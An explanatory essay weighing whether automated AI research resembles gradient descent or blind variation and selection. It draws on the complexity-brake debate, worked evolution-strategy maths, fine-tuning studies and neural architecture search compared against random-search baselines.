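# Does AI-driven AI research work like gradient descent or like blind variation and selection?

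## The complexity brake and the reply that optimisation needs no understanding

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems. A language model proposes a change to a network's design, data or training code, writes and runs a program to test it, and uses the result to choose what to try next. Human researchers have done the same work for decades and still do much of it.

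Some people think AI-driven AI research works like gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, in which every step uses information about which direction leads to improvement. Others think it works more like biological evolution, which produces variants with little information about which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do. The disagreement matters most for forecasts of a fast takeoff, meaning a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years, with AI systems making the improvements. If improvements get harder to find as the systems grow more complicated, the rise may stall. How much harder they get depends partly on whether the search has any information about which changes will help.

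### The argument from complexity

The best-known case for a stall dates from 2011, when Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. Their target was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had extrapolated exponential trends in computing to a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed all human intelligence combined. Wladawsky-Berger (2015), who sides with Allen, reproduces long extracts from the essay. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

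1. Faster computers are not enough. Human-level AI also needs much smarter software.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of intelligence.
3. Understanding a complex natural system gets harder the further one goes.
4. So progress towards the software slows down, however fast the chips become.

Allen and Greaves used the term "complexity brake" for the way understanding gets harder as it advances. Their main example was the brain. A computer has billions of identical transistors in regular arrays, whereas evolution has refined each structure in the brain for a particular job, and neuroscientists find more variation the closer they look. Each advance requires more specialised knowledge and makes scientists revise what they thought they had settled. Allen and Greaves granted that this must end one day, since the brain has a finite number of neurons, but they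 expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

A commenter in the online discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* complained that Allen cared too much about replicating human intelligence. This is only partly fair, because Allen and Greaves also considered AI not based on neuroscience. They thought the brake would apply there too, since researchers would need many new discoveries and some Nobel-quality theories before they could build a mind from scratch.

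Allen and Greaves's argument depends mainly on the premise that scientists must understand cognition before they can reproduce it in software. *Existential risk from AI*, a site that maps arguments on the subject, reproduces a blunt version: until scientists know in depth how cognition works, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity." A LessWrong essay, *the dark side of cognition hypothesis*, also treats a sufficient understanding of human cognition as a precondition for capturing it in a machine.

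The evidence for the brake itself was thin. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction of the essay, points out that Allen's claims about rates of progress are all qualitative. Even if progress is slow and the distance is long, it doesn't follow that nobody arrives by a particular date; for that one needs a measure of the speed and of the distance. The economist Arnold Kling saw the same brake in cancer research and macroeconomics. Under his post, Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, a reader objected that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another answered that Newton had uncovered complexity nobody knew was there. Both readers have a point, and neither gives a rate. (Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, does put numbers on a related argument.)

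### Building what nobody understands

Cannon (2011) replied almost at once, on 13 October 2011, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. He conceded that brains are enormously complex but denied that this matters, because "the Singularity does not require understanding." His route to the Singularity was brain scanning. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially, so people would eventually be able to copy a brain in enough detail that the copy would think, whether or not anyone knew how.

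The capable AI systems of the 2020s came from training runs, not from scanned brains. But Cannon's general point doesn't depend on scanning, and two other examples support it much better. Evolution produced the human brain without anyone understanding it. Training produces networks that write essays and computer programs, and the engineers who train them cannot explain in any detail how the networks do it.

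The idea that optimisation needs no understanding predates Allen and Greaves's essay. In the paper that proposed the imitation game, Turing (1950) suggested that people might build a simple "child machine" and educate it instead of programming an adult mind. He remarked that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Allen and Greaves in effect assumed that AI would have to work like ordinary computing.

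Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found the same pattern in the history of computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the domain into their programs. This helped for a while, but the gains levelled off, and a general method that could use far more computation eventually won. The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of people who had spent years encoding knowledge of chess. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs full of facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

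The essay is a good foil for Allen and Greaves because Sutton agrees with them about complexity. He calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and concludes that researchers should stop trying to write those contents down and build only the methods that can find them. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, judges that large language models have since proved the lesson truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, at least for problems of search and learning with a lot of data.

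The brain may also be a poor guide to how hard AI is to build. Kokotajlo observes in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that evolution makes intricate and mysterious things by default, even where a crude design would work. A brain ten times the size would have needed ten times the energy and made birth more dangerous, so evolution produced clever ways to get more from a smaller one. Engineers can just build the bigger thing. Much about birds was still unexplained when the Wright brothers flew. The power-to-weight ratio of engines, which had just reached that of bird muscle, seems to have determined the decade in which powered flight arrived. Kokotajlo rightly calls the analogy weak evidence, since it is one case. His logical point is stronger: anyone who argues that AI is hard to build because the brain has some impressive property has to show both that AI needs the property and that researchers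 won't find it soon.

### Gradient descent and evolutionary algorithms

A procedure can improve a neural network by repeating fairly simple arithmetic an enormous number of times, without any understanding of the network.

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has many billions of them. To train one, engineers first choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight, so it gives the direction to change each weight to lower the loss and how much difference a small change would make. Gradient descent moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, computes the gradient again, and repeats.

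With a single weight the whole thing fits on the back of an envelope. Take a model that multiplies its input by w, and give it one example: the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. Let the loss be the squared error, (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the model outputs 2 and the loss is 16. Calculus gives the slope as 4(2w − 6), which is −16 at this point, and the minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. The update rule is:

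new w = old w − (learning rate × slope)

With a learning rate of 0.05, w moves from 1 to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w gradually closer to 3, where the loss is zero. The learning rate sets the size of the steps and is easy to get wrong. At 0.3, the first step overshoots to w = 5.8 and raises the loss to 31.36.

Nothing here requires a theory of what w is for. The same is true of a network with billions of weights, where an algorithm called backpropagation computes every slope at once, using about as much computation as evaluating the loss a few times. The gradient is very good information about which way to move, but it contains no explanation of why that way is better.

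An evolutionary algorithm needs less information than gradient descent. It makes altered copies of a candidate, scores each one, keeps the best and repeats from there. If it starts at w = 1 on the same toy problem, random changes might produce four copies with w at 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.5. Their losses are 27.04, 17.64, 11.56 and 9, so the algorithm keeps 1.5, discards the rest and makes altered copies of 1.5.

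The algorithm never computes a slope, so it can work on things that have none, such as the text of a computer program. But it needs a lot of testing. Two of the four copies moved in the wrong direction even with only one number to vary. With a billion weights, a random change hardly lines up at all with the direction of steepest improvement. This is a large part of why engineers train networks with gradients whenever they can.

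### The loop around the training run

Someone had to choose that learning rate, though. Gradient descent will not find it by adjusting w.

Suppose an AI agent doing a researcher's job is training a small language model. Engineers usually schedule the learning rate so that training takes large steps early and small ones towards the end. The agent suspects that the steps start shrinking too late, so it edits the schedule, runs the training for six hours, and checks the loss on text the model has not seen. The loss is 3.25, down from 3.28 with the old schedule, so the agent keeps the change and thinks about what to try next.

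There are two searches here, one inside the other. The inner loop is the training run, in which gradient descent adjusts the weights. The outer loop searches over everything the training run takes as given, including the schedule, the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the loss and the code. In those six hours the inner loop might take tens of thousands of steps, calculating a new slope for every weight at each step. The outer loop took one step and got one number. A gap of 0.03 may be luck, since two runs that differ only in their random starting weights also end with slightly different scores.

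Turing's proposal also had this structure. He divided his problem into the child programme and its education, and said that nobody should expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He compared this to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection.

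Once the inner loop is separated from the outer loop, the reply to Allen and Greaves covers less than it seemed to. Deep learning shows that the inner loop can produce a capable network that nobody understands. A fast takeoff also requires AI systems to keep finding better ways to train AI systems, which is outer-loop work. The outer loop lacks the gradient that guides the inner loop. Its score arrives only at the end of a long, expensive run, and many of its choices are discrete, so there is no slope between two different architectures or two versions of a data-cleaning script. For some continuous settings, such as the learning rate, researchers can compute slopes by differentiating through the training run, though this takes a lot of extra computation. They can't do the same for the decision to rewrite the training code. The agent can also use the loss curve, the error logs and its knowledge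 of earlier experiments, which may help a great deal but don't supply a gradient.

The history of deep learning doesn't settle the matter either, because people were running the outer loop the whole time. Human researchers devised and tested the general methods that win in Sutton's examples, such as hidden Markov models for speech, convolution for vision and learning by self-play for Go. How much understanding that took is an open question. Sutton's lesson is that researchers did well to leave their knowledge of chess or phonetics out of their systems, but they may still have needed a good deal of knowledge about learning algorithms to develop these methods.

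Evolution looks like the better precedent, because it did produce the brain's learning machinery. It shows that an outer loop can succeed without any understanding, but not that it can do so quickly, and Allen and Greaves were arguing about speed. The sceptic in Kokotajlo's imaginary dialogue likewise objects that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals.

Kokotajlo answers that engineers can search far more efficiently than evolution did, and that larger networks and longer training make a working design easier to find. But he also sketches a counterargument that he thinks is good, though he doesn't yet accept it. If transformative AI has to learn from as little data as people do, and larger networks alone won't get there, then someone has to search for a new architecture. That search might take many generations of large populations, and a few extra orders of magnitude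 of computing power might not be enough to run them. This argument again relies on the complexity brake, but applies it to training methods instead of the brain.

Some people would run the outer loop without looking for principles. *The Anti-Singularity*, a LessWrong post whose author hopes the idea is wrong, describes a proposal by Jiayi Weng to give up on beautiful general abstractions and have language models iterate tirelessly on complicated designs until they solve the task at hand. Turing called survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages" and thought an intelligent experimenter should beat it. He argued that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of the kind of mutation that will fix it, but he offered no evidence that experimenters can usually trace the cause.

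## What makes a search step informed or blind

Turing's experimenter beats survival of the fittest only if he knows something about a mutation before he tests it. In AI research, the proposer is whatever generates the candidates, whether a person, a language model or a random number generator. The comparison with evolution implies that the proposer lacks this knowledge, while the comparison with gradient descent implies that it has some. But both comparisons also imply other features, such as the size of the steps and what happens to the failures, and these features don't always occur together.

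### Blind does not mean random

The term "blind variation" comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who published *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* in 1960. He theorized that people arrive at new ideas by trying possibilities without knowing which will work, then keeping the ones that do.

Campbell never claimed that blind trials had to be random. Simonton (2022) admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that he mistakenly equated blindness with randomness for years. He says that systematic searches, such as grids and scans, can also produce blind variations. An engineer who tries learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 in that order isn't choosing at random, but the order isn't based on which rate is likely to work. Campbell offered examples and a few criteria instead of an exact definition,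 and he later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified". The new word is clumsier, but it makes clearer that nobody has a good reason, before the test, to expect the particular idea to succeed.

Simonton turned this into a matter of degree. He describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1:

- p is the probability that the person comes up with the idea straight away.
- u is how useful the idea turns out to be.
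- v is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand, from 0 for ignorance, through about 0.5 for an educated guess, to 1 for full expertise.

The idea's "sightedness" is s = p × u × v. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores 1 because a mathematician thinks of the formula first, it works, and she knows it will. Simonton's example of a mostly blind search is James Watson fitting together models of the four DNA bases. Watson knew one of four arrangements had to be right but not which, so v was about 0.25 for each. Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases in DNA, would have made the search much more sighted, but Watson didn't use them.

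Simonton reports that the psychologist Robert Sternberg likened the theory to a "conventional religious faith", and that other critics think expertise guides creative people towards good ideas. He replies, fairly, that these critics rarely define guidance and disagree when they do, but his own definitions also cause trouble. He defines the creativity of an idea as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), so anything that raises p or v lowers creativity and raises sightedness by definition. His earlier paper, *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), sets out to explain why creativity is inversely related to sightedness, but much of the explanation is in the algebra. *Without Miracles*, a book on selection theories, discusses a similar worry about Campbell's broader claim that blind variation lies behind "all genuine increases in knowledge". If nothing could contradict that claim,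 it is true by definition and predicts very little.

For AI research, v is the useful part of the formula. Suppose the agent from the learning-rate example has p = 0.6 and v = 0.5 for its new schedule. Then s is 0.3 if the schedule works perfectly and 0 if it fails completely, even though the agent knew the same amount beforehand in both cases. Simonton seems to see this, because his preferred measure of blindness uses v alone.

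Nobody can measure v directly in a language model. A practical substitute is to compare the model's proposals with those of a proposer that lacks its knowledge, giving both the same number of trials. Random changes to the characters of a program nearly always break it, so a language model that merely writes valid code will look well informed by comparison. Testing whether the model's proposals reflect any knowledge of training networks requires comparing them with random changes that also run.

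Another argument would make the whole question trivial. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica project, grants that people usually have expectations about what will work, but holds that these expectations came from earlier trial and error. A language model's hunches about learning rates would then come from the trial and error of human engineers, through what they wrote down. This may well be right about where the hunches came from, but it doesn't bear on speed, because good hunches still reduce the number of trials the model needs now.

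Campbell's remarks on the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, give a more helpful picture. The program used rules of thumb to avoid trying every possible proof. The forum thread *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes Campbell's further claim that beyond what is already known, "new discoveries must be produced by a blind generation of alternatives." The participants disagree about whether he meant to call the rules of thumb blind too. The more natural reading is that he meant only that the search is blind among the options left after knowledge has narrowed them. Most research probably works this way.

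### Four properties of a search step

When people call a search blind or informed, they mix up at least four properties: what the proposer knows before the trial, how much it learns from the result, how large and continuous the step is, and whether gains accumulate. The table compares six familiar cases on each property.

| Search step | Knowledge before the trial | Feedback after it | Size and continuity | Do gains accumulate? |
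|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random draw | None, apart from the limits of the search space | One score | A jump to anywhere | No; only the best draw survives |
| Mutation with selection | None about direction | One score per copy | Usually small | Yes |
| Hyperparameter sweep | A sensible range, chosen by a person | One score per setting | Fixed intervals | Not within the sweep |
| Physicist's predicted experiment | A theory that forecasts the result | A measurement, which may show where the theory fails | Any size | Yes, as theory |
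| Language model's code edit | Disputed | A score, often with logs and error messages | One character or a complete rewrite; discrete | If the next edit starts from the best program so far |
| True gradient step | The slope for every weight | A new slope for every weight | Small and continuous | Yes |

Gradient descent and evolution by mutation are alike in the last two columns. Both usually take small steps and both build on earlier gains, so neither of these features can show which of them AI research resembles. The differences are in knowledge and feedback, and for gradient descent these are nearly the same thing. Backpropagation measures the slopes where the network currently stands, and those measurements are everything the optimiser knows when it picks the next step. (Practical optimisers also keep running averages of earlier slopes.)

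The gradient is informative only near the current parameters, which is why too high a learning rate made the step overshoot in the earlier example. A physicist with a good theory can predict what will happen under conditions nobody has tried. So a research agent could be less informed than gradient descent about small changes but better informed about large ones.

Selection is separate from how informed the proposals are. An engineer can discard bad ideas from a well-informed proposer as easily as those from a random number generator, and a good result after a thousand tests may have little to do with the quality of the proposals. Steps based on the written feedback that a language model gets from logs are hard to classify as informed or blind, because the feedback contains more information than a score but may not show which change would improve the result.

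### Getting a gradient out of scores

The two categories also overlap. An algorithm that does nothing except make random changes and score them can estimate a gradient.

The four altered copies in the earlier example started at w = 1. Their changes were −0.6, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.5, and their losses were 27.04, 17.64, 11.56 and 9. Mutation with selection keeps only the last copy, but the four losses together can also be used to estimate how fast the loss falls as w rises. The average loss is 16.31, so the copies were better than average by −10.73, −1.33, 4.75 and 7.31. Multiplying each of these by its change and averaging the results gives about 2.91. Dividing that by the variance of the changes, about 0.177, gives an estimate of 16.5. The true rate at w = 1 is 16.

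Nobody used any calculus on the loss to get this, and the two copies that moved the wrong way helped as much as the two that moved the right way. Modern evolution strategies rely on the same trick. Their update rule is:

new weights = old weights + (α / N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here N is the number of altered copies, each ε is the random change that made one copy, and each Z is that copy's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The step size is set by α. The update moves the weights towards changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below.

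In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles, using 30 altered copies of the model per step. The model kept improving even though, for most of the run, all 30 copies were worse than the model they came from. A method that waited for a better copy would have been stuck. The same thing happened with an image classifier of only 60,000 weights.

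Their explanation is that random changes in a space with billions of dimensions all have almost exactly the same length, so each copy loses about the same amount of performance by moving away from a good spot. The remaining differences between copies mostly reflect the slope. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tested 300 directions at several lengths. Directions that scored relatively well at one length tended to do so at others, even where every copy was worse than the original. They also tried following only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the length of a normal step. The model still learned, but clearly less well than when all 30 scores contributed.

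Dailey and colleagues call this method a paradigm shift and say its mechanism differs from gradient descent. This seems overstated, because in their own mathematical model the useful part of each update lies along the gradient and the rest is noise. The method can reasonably be called a very noisy form of gradient ascent on the score that uses blind variation to measure the gradient.

The number of copies needed depends on how much information each score provides. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. One team needed only a single pair of opposite changes per step when the score was cross-entropy, which reflects how much probability the model gave to the right answer. Another seemed to need about 30 copies when the score was just right or wrong. With too few copies and a coarse score, almost no pair differs in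 a way the algorithm can use. The paper also attributes some failures of very small populations to the rescaling of scores, so coarse scores aren't the only cause.

### The cost of lacking a direction

How much efficiency a search loses without a gradient depends on how many parameters it adjusts, and this loss can be calculated for mutation with selection.

Suppose the loss is a round bowl in d dimensions, meaning that it equals the squared distance R from the best point. The algorithm makes one random change at a time and keeps it if the loss falls. For a random change of length L, the part that points towards the bottom is about L × z / √d, where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The rest of the movement is sideways, which on a bowl means uphill. The new squared distance is therefore roughly

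R² − 2RLz/√d + L²

The change has to be short, or the L² term outweighs any progress. Write its length as L = cR/√d. For large d, the distance then shrinks by a fraction of about (cz − c²/2) / d, and the algorithm keeps the change only if this fraction is positive. The average gain per trial, counting failures as zero, is greatest at c ≈ 1.22. About 27% of changes then succeed, and the average trial reduces the distance by about 0.2/d of its current value. Cutting the distance by a factor of e (about 2.7) therefore takes around 5d trials.

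For 10 dimensions this is about 50 trials. For a billion it is about 5 billion, which would take more than 150 years at one test per second, and the next factor of 2.7 would take just as long. Gradient descent with the right learning rate reaches the bottom of a round bowl in one step, because the slope points straight at it. Real losses are not round, so gradient descent needs many steps on them, but that can still be far fewer than 5 billion.

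Scoring methods that waste less information still have this problem to some degree. Changing each weight in turn would measure every slope directly, but that also takes d extra tests. In general, a single score gives only one number, and there are d unknown slopes.

The penalty may be far smaller in the outer loop, which has far fewer numbers to choose than a billion weights. A training script might have 30 numerical settings that anyone would think of changing, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. If the loss were a round bowl in those 30 settings, mutation would need about 150 trials per factor of 2.7. With six-hour runs one after another, that would take a little over five weeks, which is slow but far less than 150 years.

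The estimate is optimistic in some ways. Scores from real runs are noisy, so the agent may have to repeat some of them. Settings also interact, and some matter far more than others, which stretches the bowl into a narrow valley where mutation makes slower progress. Replacing the optimiser with a newly invented one isn't a move along any of the 30 axes, and there is no obvious way to count the dimensions of a space that includes every program somebody might write.

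The estimate is pessimistic in that it counts every setting, even those that don't affect the score. If 25 of the 30 settings make no difference, the search behaves as if it had 5 dimensions. The difficulty depends on the number of directions in which the score varies, often called the effective dimension, which can be far smaller than the number of settings.

### Random changes to pretrained models

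The best evidence on effective dimension comes from fine-tuning large language models, where random search seemed likely to fail. Engineers first pretrain a model with gradient descent on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it, or adjust it further, for particular tasks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights, using an evolution strategy that changed all the weights. They used 30 copies of the model per step, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on networks at least a thousand times smaller.

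Qiu and colleagues mainly tested their method on Countdown, a task in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Their method raised a model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% correct to 60.5%. The best standard reinforcement learning run on the same model reached 32.5%, even though they tuned the reinforcement learning settings separately for each model and used one fixed group of settings for their own method. The result is weaker evidence against gradients than it seems, because both methods relied on noisy estimates. A right-or-wrong score has no slope, so reinforcement learning also has to estimate a direction from a sample of scored answers.

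A run of 500 steps with 30 copies per step, the length Dailey and colleagues used, tests 15,000 altered models. The bowl calculation gives 35 billion trials for 7 billion weights. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because fine-tuning starts from a good model and has a different goal, but something is clearly wrong with treating all 7 billion directions as if they mattered.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) dropped the repeated steps. They made up to 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, each with a different random change, and kept the 50 that scored best on a small set of questions. They then combined those copies' answers to new questions by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard fine-tuning methods for the same amount of training computation, though most of those methods gave a single answer without a vote. A larger share of the random changes helped in larger models.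 Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists so dense that random guessing finds them.

Their control experiments limit the claim. Random changes did almost nothing for a network without pretraining, and failed on an early language model with 0.1 billion weights. In a toy version, random changes helped a small network predict straight lines if it had first trained on many kinds of curve. They didn't help an untrained network, because no similar networks were useful, or a network trained only on straight lines, because it had nothing left to gain. On a set of school maths problems, 19.0 percentage points of the final accuracy came from fixing the format of answers that were already right, and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model got wrong.

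Other teams have since cast doubt on the thicket. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gains, then left the model's weights unchanged and instead added a fixed random preference for some words over others. On one maths benchmark, a model that scored 63.3% by itself reached 74.7% with random changes to its weights and 81.3% with random word preferences, at the same number of trials. A plain majority vote over ordinary answers, without any selection, reached 77.7%. So varied answers and voting can produce much of the gain, whatever lies near the original weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) made 300 random changes to each of 18 models and kept the 20 that scored best. On fresh questions, an average of only one in five of these still beat the original model, and for six of the models none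 did, which suggests that many of the apparent specialists had been lucky.

These objections apply less to the results of Qiu and colleagues, because their method ends with one model and doesn't use a vote. *Hyper-ES* (2026) raises a more relevant objection. It argues that evolution strategies should be ineffective and unstable in a billion dimensions unless one first reduces the number of dimensions, because nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the useful one. The geometry is correct. Dailey and colleagues calculate that with 7 billion weights and 30 copies, each step moves the model about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. Yet the model improves, so most of those directions must be close to harmless.

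Dailey and colleagues use a formula that makes this precise. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the curvature of the score in each direction, that is, how sharply it bends downwards as the weights move away. The effective rank is

(q₁ + q₂ + …)² / (q₁² + q₂² + …)

If all d directions curve equally, this equals d. If 100 directions curve equally and the rest are flat, it equals 100, no matter how many are flat. An older result is consistent with the second case. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can fine-tune common pretrained models about as well as adjusting all the weights. Gan and Isola cite a more extreme case from 2026, in which another team taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by updating 13 parameters.

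Random search works here on models that gradient descent has already pretrained, so its success doesn't show that it can replace gradient descent. After pretraining, relatively few directions matter, so a search can succeed with very little information.

The outer loop could be in a similar position. Today's training recipes come from decades of human work, and an agent that starts from a good one may need to adjust only a few things. Blind variation could then be quite productive near existing methods but useless for finding a new kind of method from scratch. The experiments on pretrained weights don't test this. They show that a space with very many dimensions can have a tiny effective dimension, but they don't show how many directions matter in the space of training programs.

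### What more trials can buy

There is also a simpler way to make up for a poor proposer, which is to run more trials and keep the best.

Suppose the proposer's ideas vary in quality according to a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. The expected quality of the best of N independent ideas, in standard deviations above the average idea, is:

| Number of trials | Expected best |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
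| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The first tenfold increase adds 0.97 and the next adds only 0.73. For large N, the expected best grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln N). A proposer whose average idea is one standard deviation better raises the expected best by 1.0 at any N. At 100 trials, this takes the expected best from 2.51 to 3.51, and the weaker proposer needs about 2,600 trials to catch up. At six hours per run, this modest amount of foresight saves about 15,000 hours of training. The weaker proposer needs proportionally more trials to catch up as the search grows, about 110 to match the better proposer's 10, but more than 50,000 to match its 1,000.

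Noisy scores make brute force even less attractive. If luck varies as much as true quality, the idea that scores highest in 100 trials is partly good and partly lucky, and its true quality is only about 1.77 standard deviations above average. The disappointing results on fresh questions in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* look like an example of this.

Accumulating gains can help a blind proposer a great deal. Suppose that random changes have normally distributed effects, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, and that gains add up. The best of 100 trials from the same starting point then has an expected gain of 2.51 units. Ten rounds of ten trials, each starting from the previous winner, have an expected gain of 15.4. This assumes that the tenth round offers changes as good as the first, which a believer in the complexity brake would deny. But mutation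 with selection gets most of its power from building on earlier gains, and comparisons with pure random sampling leave that out.

The number of extra trials that foresight can replace also depends on the bell curve, which has very thin tails. The tails may be thicker for research ideas. Most ideas do nothing or make things worse, but occasionally one is worth hundreds of ordinary improvements. Suppose instead that gains start at 1 and the chance of a gain larger than x is 1/x³. Large gains are then rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The expected best of 10 trials is about 2.9, of 100 about 6.3, and of 1,000 about 13.5, so each tenfold increase in trials more than doubles the result. If a better proposer adds one standard deviation to every idea, its advantage at 100 trials is worth only about 50 extra trials, compared with 2,500 under the bell curve.

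The value of the better proposer's knowledge depends, though, on how it changes the gains. If it doubles every gain instead of adding a fixed amount, it helps as much as running eight times as many trials at any N, because doubling x divides 1/x³ by eight. Knowledge that makes rare large successes more likely is worth far more than knowledge that helps a proposer avoid silly mistakes, which raises the average but does little to improve the best idea. The more valuable kind may also be harder to notice, because most of the proposer's ideas will still fail.

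*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) gives direct evidence that the average and the best result can move in opposite directions. Language models wrote programs for mathematical problems where only the best program counts. One problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Training the model's weights with an evolution strategy raised the average score of its programs, but runs that only varied the weights at random around their starting values found a better top program. Ordinary sampling from the unchanged model worked better than either. Beck and colleagues ran each method only three times in their main comparison, and some noise settings once, so the exact ranking could change. Still, evolution strategies aim to raise the average score, and on this problem doing so made rare excellent programs less likely.

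## Architecture search and the random baselines that matched it

Neural architecture search was the largest attempt to automate part of the outer loop before language models could write training code. In its busiest years, from about 2017 to 2020, researchers built programs to select how the parts of a network connect, which people had previously done by hand. Large companies put a lot of computing power into this work. In 2019, several teams compared the leading programs with random choice and found very little difference.

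The same experiments suggest that random sampling may have matched sophisticated search because people had already filled the search space with good designs. That would weaken what otherwise looks like strong evidence that the outer loop is blind, meaning that it has little information about which designs will work.

### How architecture search works

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides architecture search systems into a search space, a search method and a way to evaluate each candidate.

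The search space is the set of designs the program may choose from. There are too many possible whole networks to search, so researchers usually searched for a small block called a cell and built the network by repeating it. One cell that several teams used for language models has eight nodes. Each node applies one of four simple functions to the output of an earlier node or to the cell's own input. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, so there are 8! × 4⁸ possible cells, or about 2.6 billion.

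The search method picks designs from the space. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, whose 2017 work started the boom, used reinforcement learning to train a "controller" network that generated designs. When a design scored well, training made similar ones more likely. Other teams used evolutionary algorithms. Random search draws each design without using earlier scores.

DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang presented in 2019, is especially relevant here because it gives the outer loop a gradient, which it gets by blending the options. Wherever the network has to use one of K operations, DARTS computes all of them and mixes the results:

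output = s₁ × o₁(x) + s₂ × o₂(x) + … + s_K × o_K(x)

The o's are the operations, and the shares s add up to 1. Each share comes from an adjustable number a:

s_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

With four operations and every a at zero, each operation gets a share of 25%. Raising one a to 1 lifts its share to about 48% and cuts the others to about 17% each. The shares vary smoothly, so backpropagation can compute how the loss changes with each a, and gradient descent can adjust them. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest share and discards the others. But the slopes were computed for the blend of operations, not for the final network.

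The evaluation method determines how many designs a search can test. Early systems trained every candidate in full, and one evolutionary search used 3,150 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Early stopping trains most candidates only briefly. Weight sharing takes even less compute because one large set of weights serves every design in the space, and each design uses the weights for the operations it contains. ENAS, a reinforcement learning method from 2018, introduced weight sharing and reduced a search to about one GPU-day. Li and Talwalkar estimated that testing one language-model cell took half a GPU-day with full training, 9 minutes with early stopping and 12 seconds with weight sharing.

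### Random search with a fair budget

Researchers had compared their methods with random search before, but they had tested few random designs. The ENAS team tested one, and the DARTS team tested 8 for language and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS had, and they tried two efficient ways to use it.

Their early-stopping version trained random designs for one pass through the data, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this up to a maximum of 300 passes per design. It tried more than 300 designs for language and more than 700 for images.

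Li and Talwalkar's weight-sharing version of random search drew a new random design for each small batch of training data and updated only the weights that design used. It then scored thousands of new random designs with the shared weights and picked the best. They ran this search four times, retrained the four winners from scratch and kept the best one, much as the DARTS team had done.

They used the two standard tests of the time. Penn Treebank is a small collection of English text, scored by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. Lower scores are better on both.

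| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search, DARTS team's version | 59.4 | 2 | 3.29% | 4 |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | 0.5 (search only) | 2.89% | 0.5 (search only) |
| ENAS, DARTS team's reproduction | 58.6 | 0.5 (search only) | 2.91% | 6 |
| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2 | 2.76% | 5 |
| DARTS, Li and Talwalkar's rerun | 55.9 | 2 | 2.78% | 10 |
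| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2 | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 1.25 | 2.85% | 9.7 |

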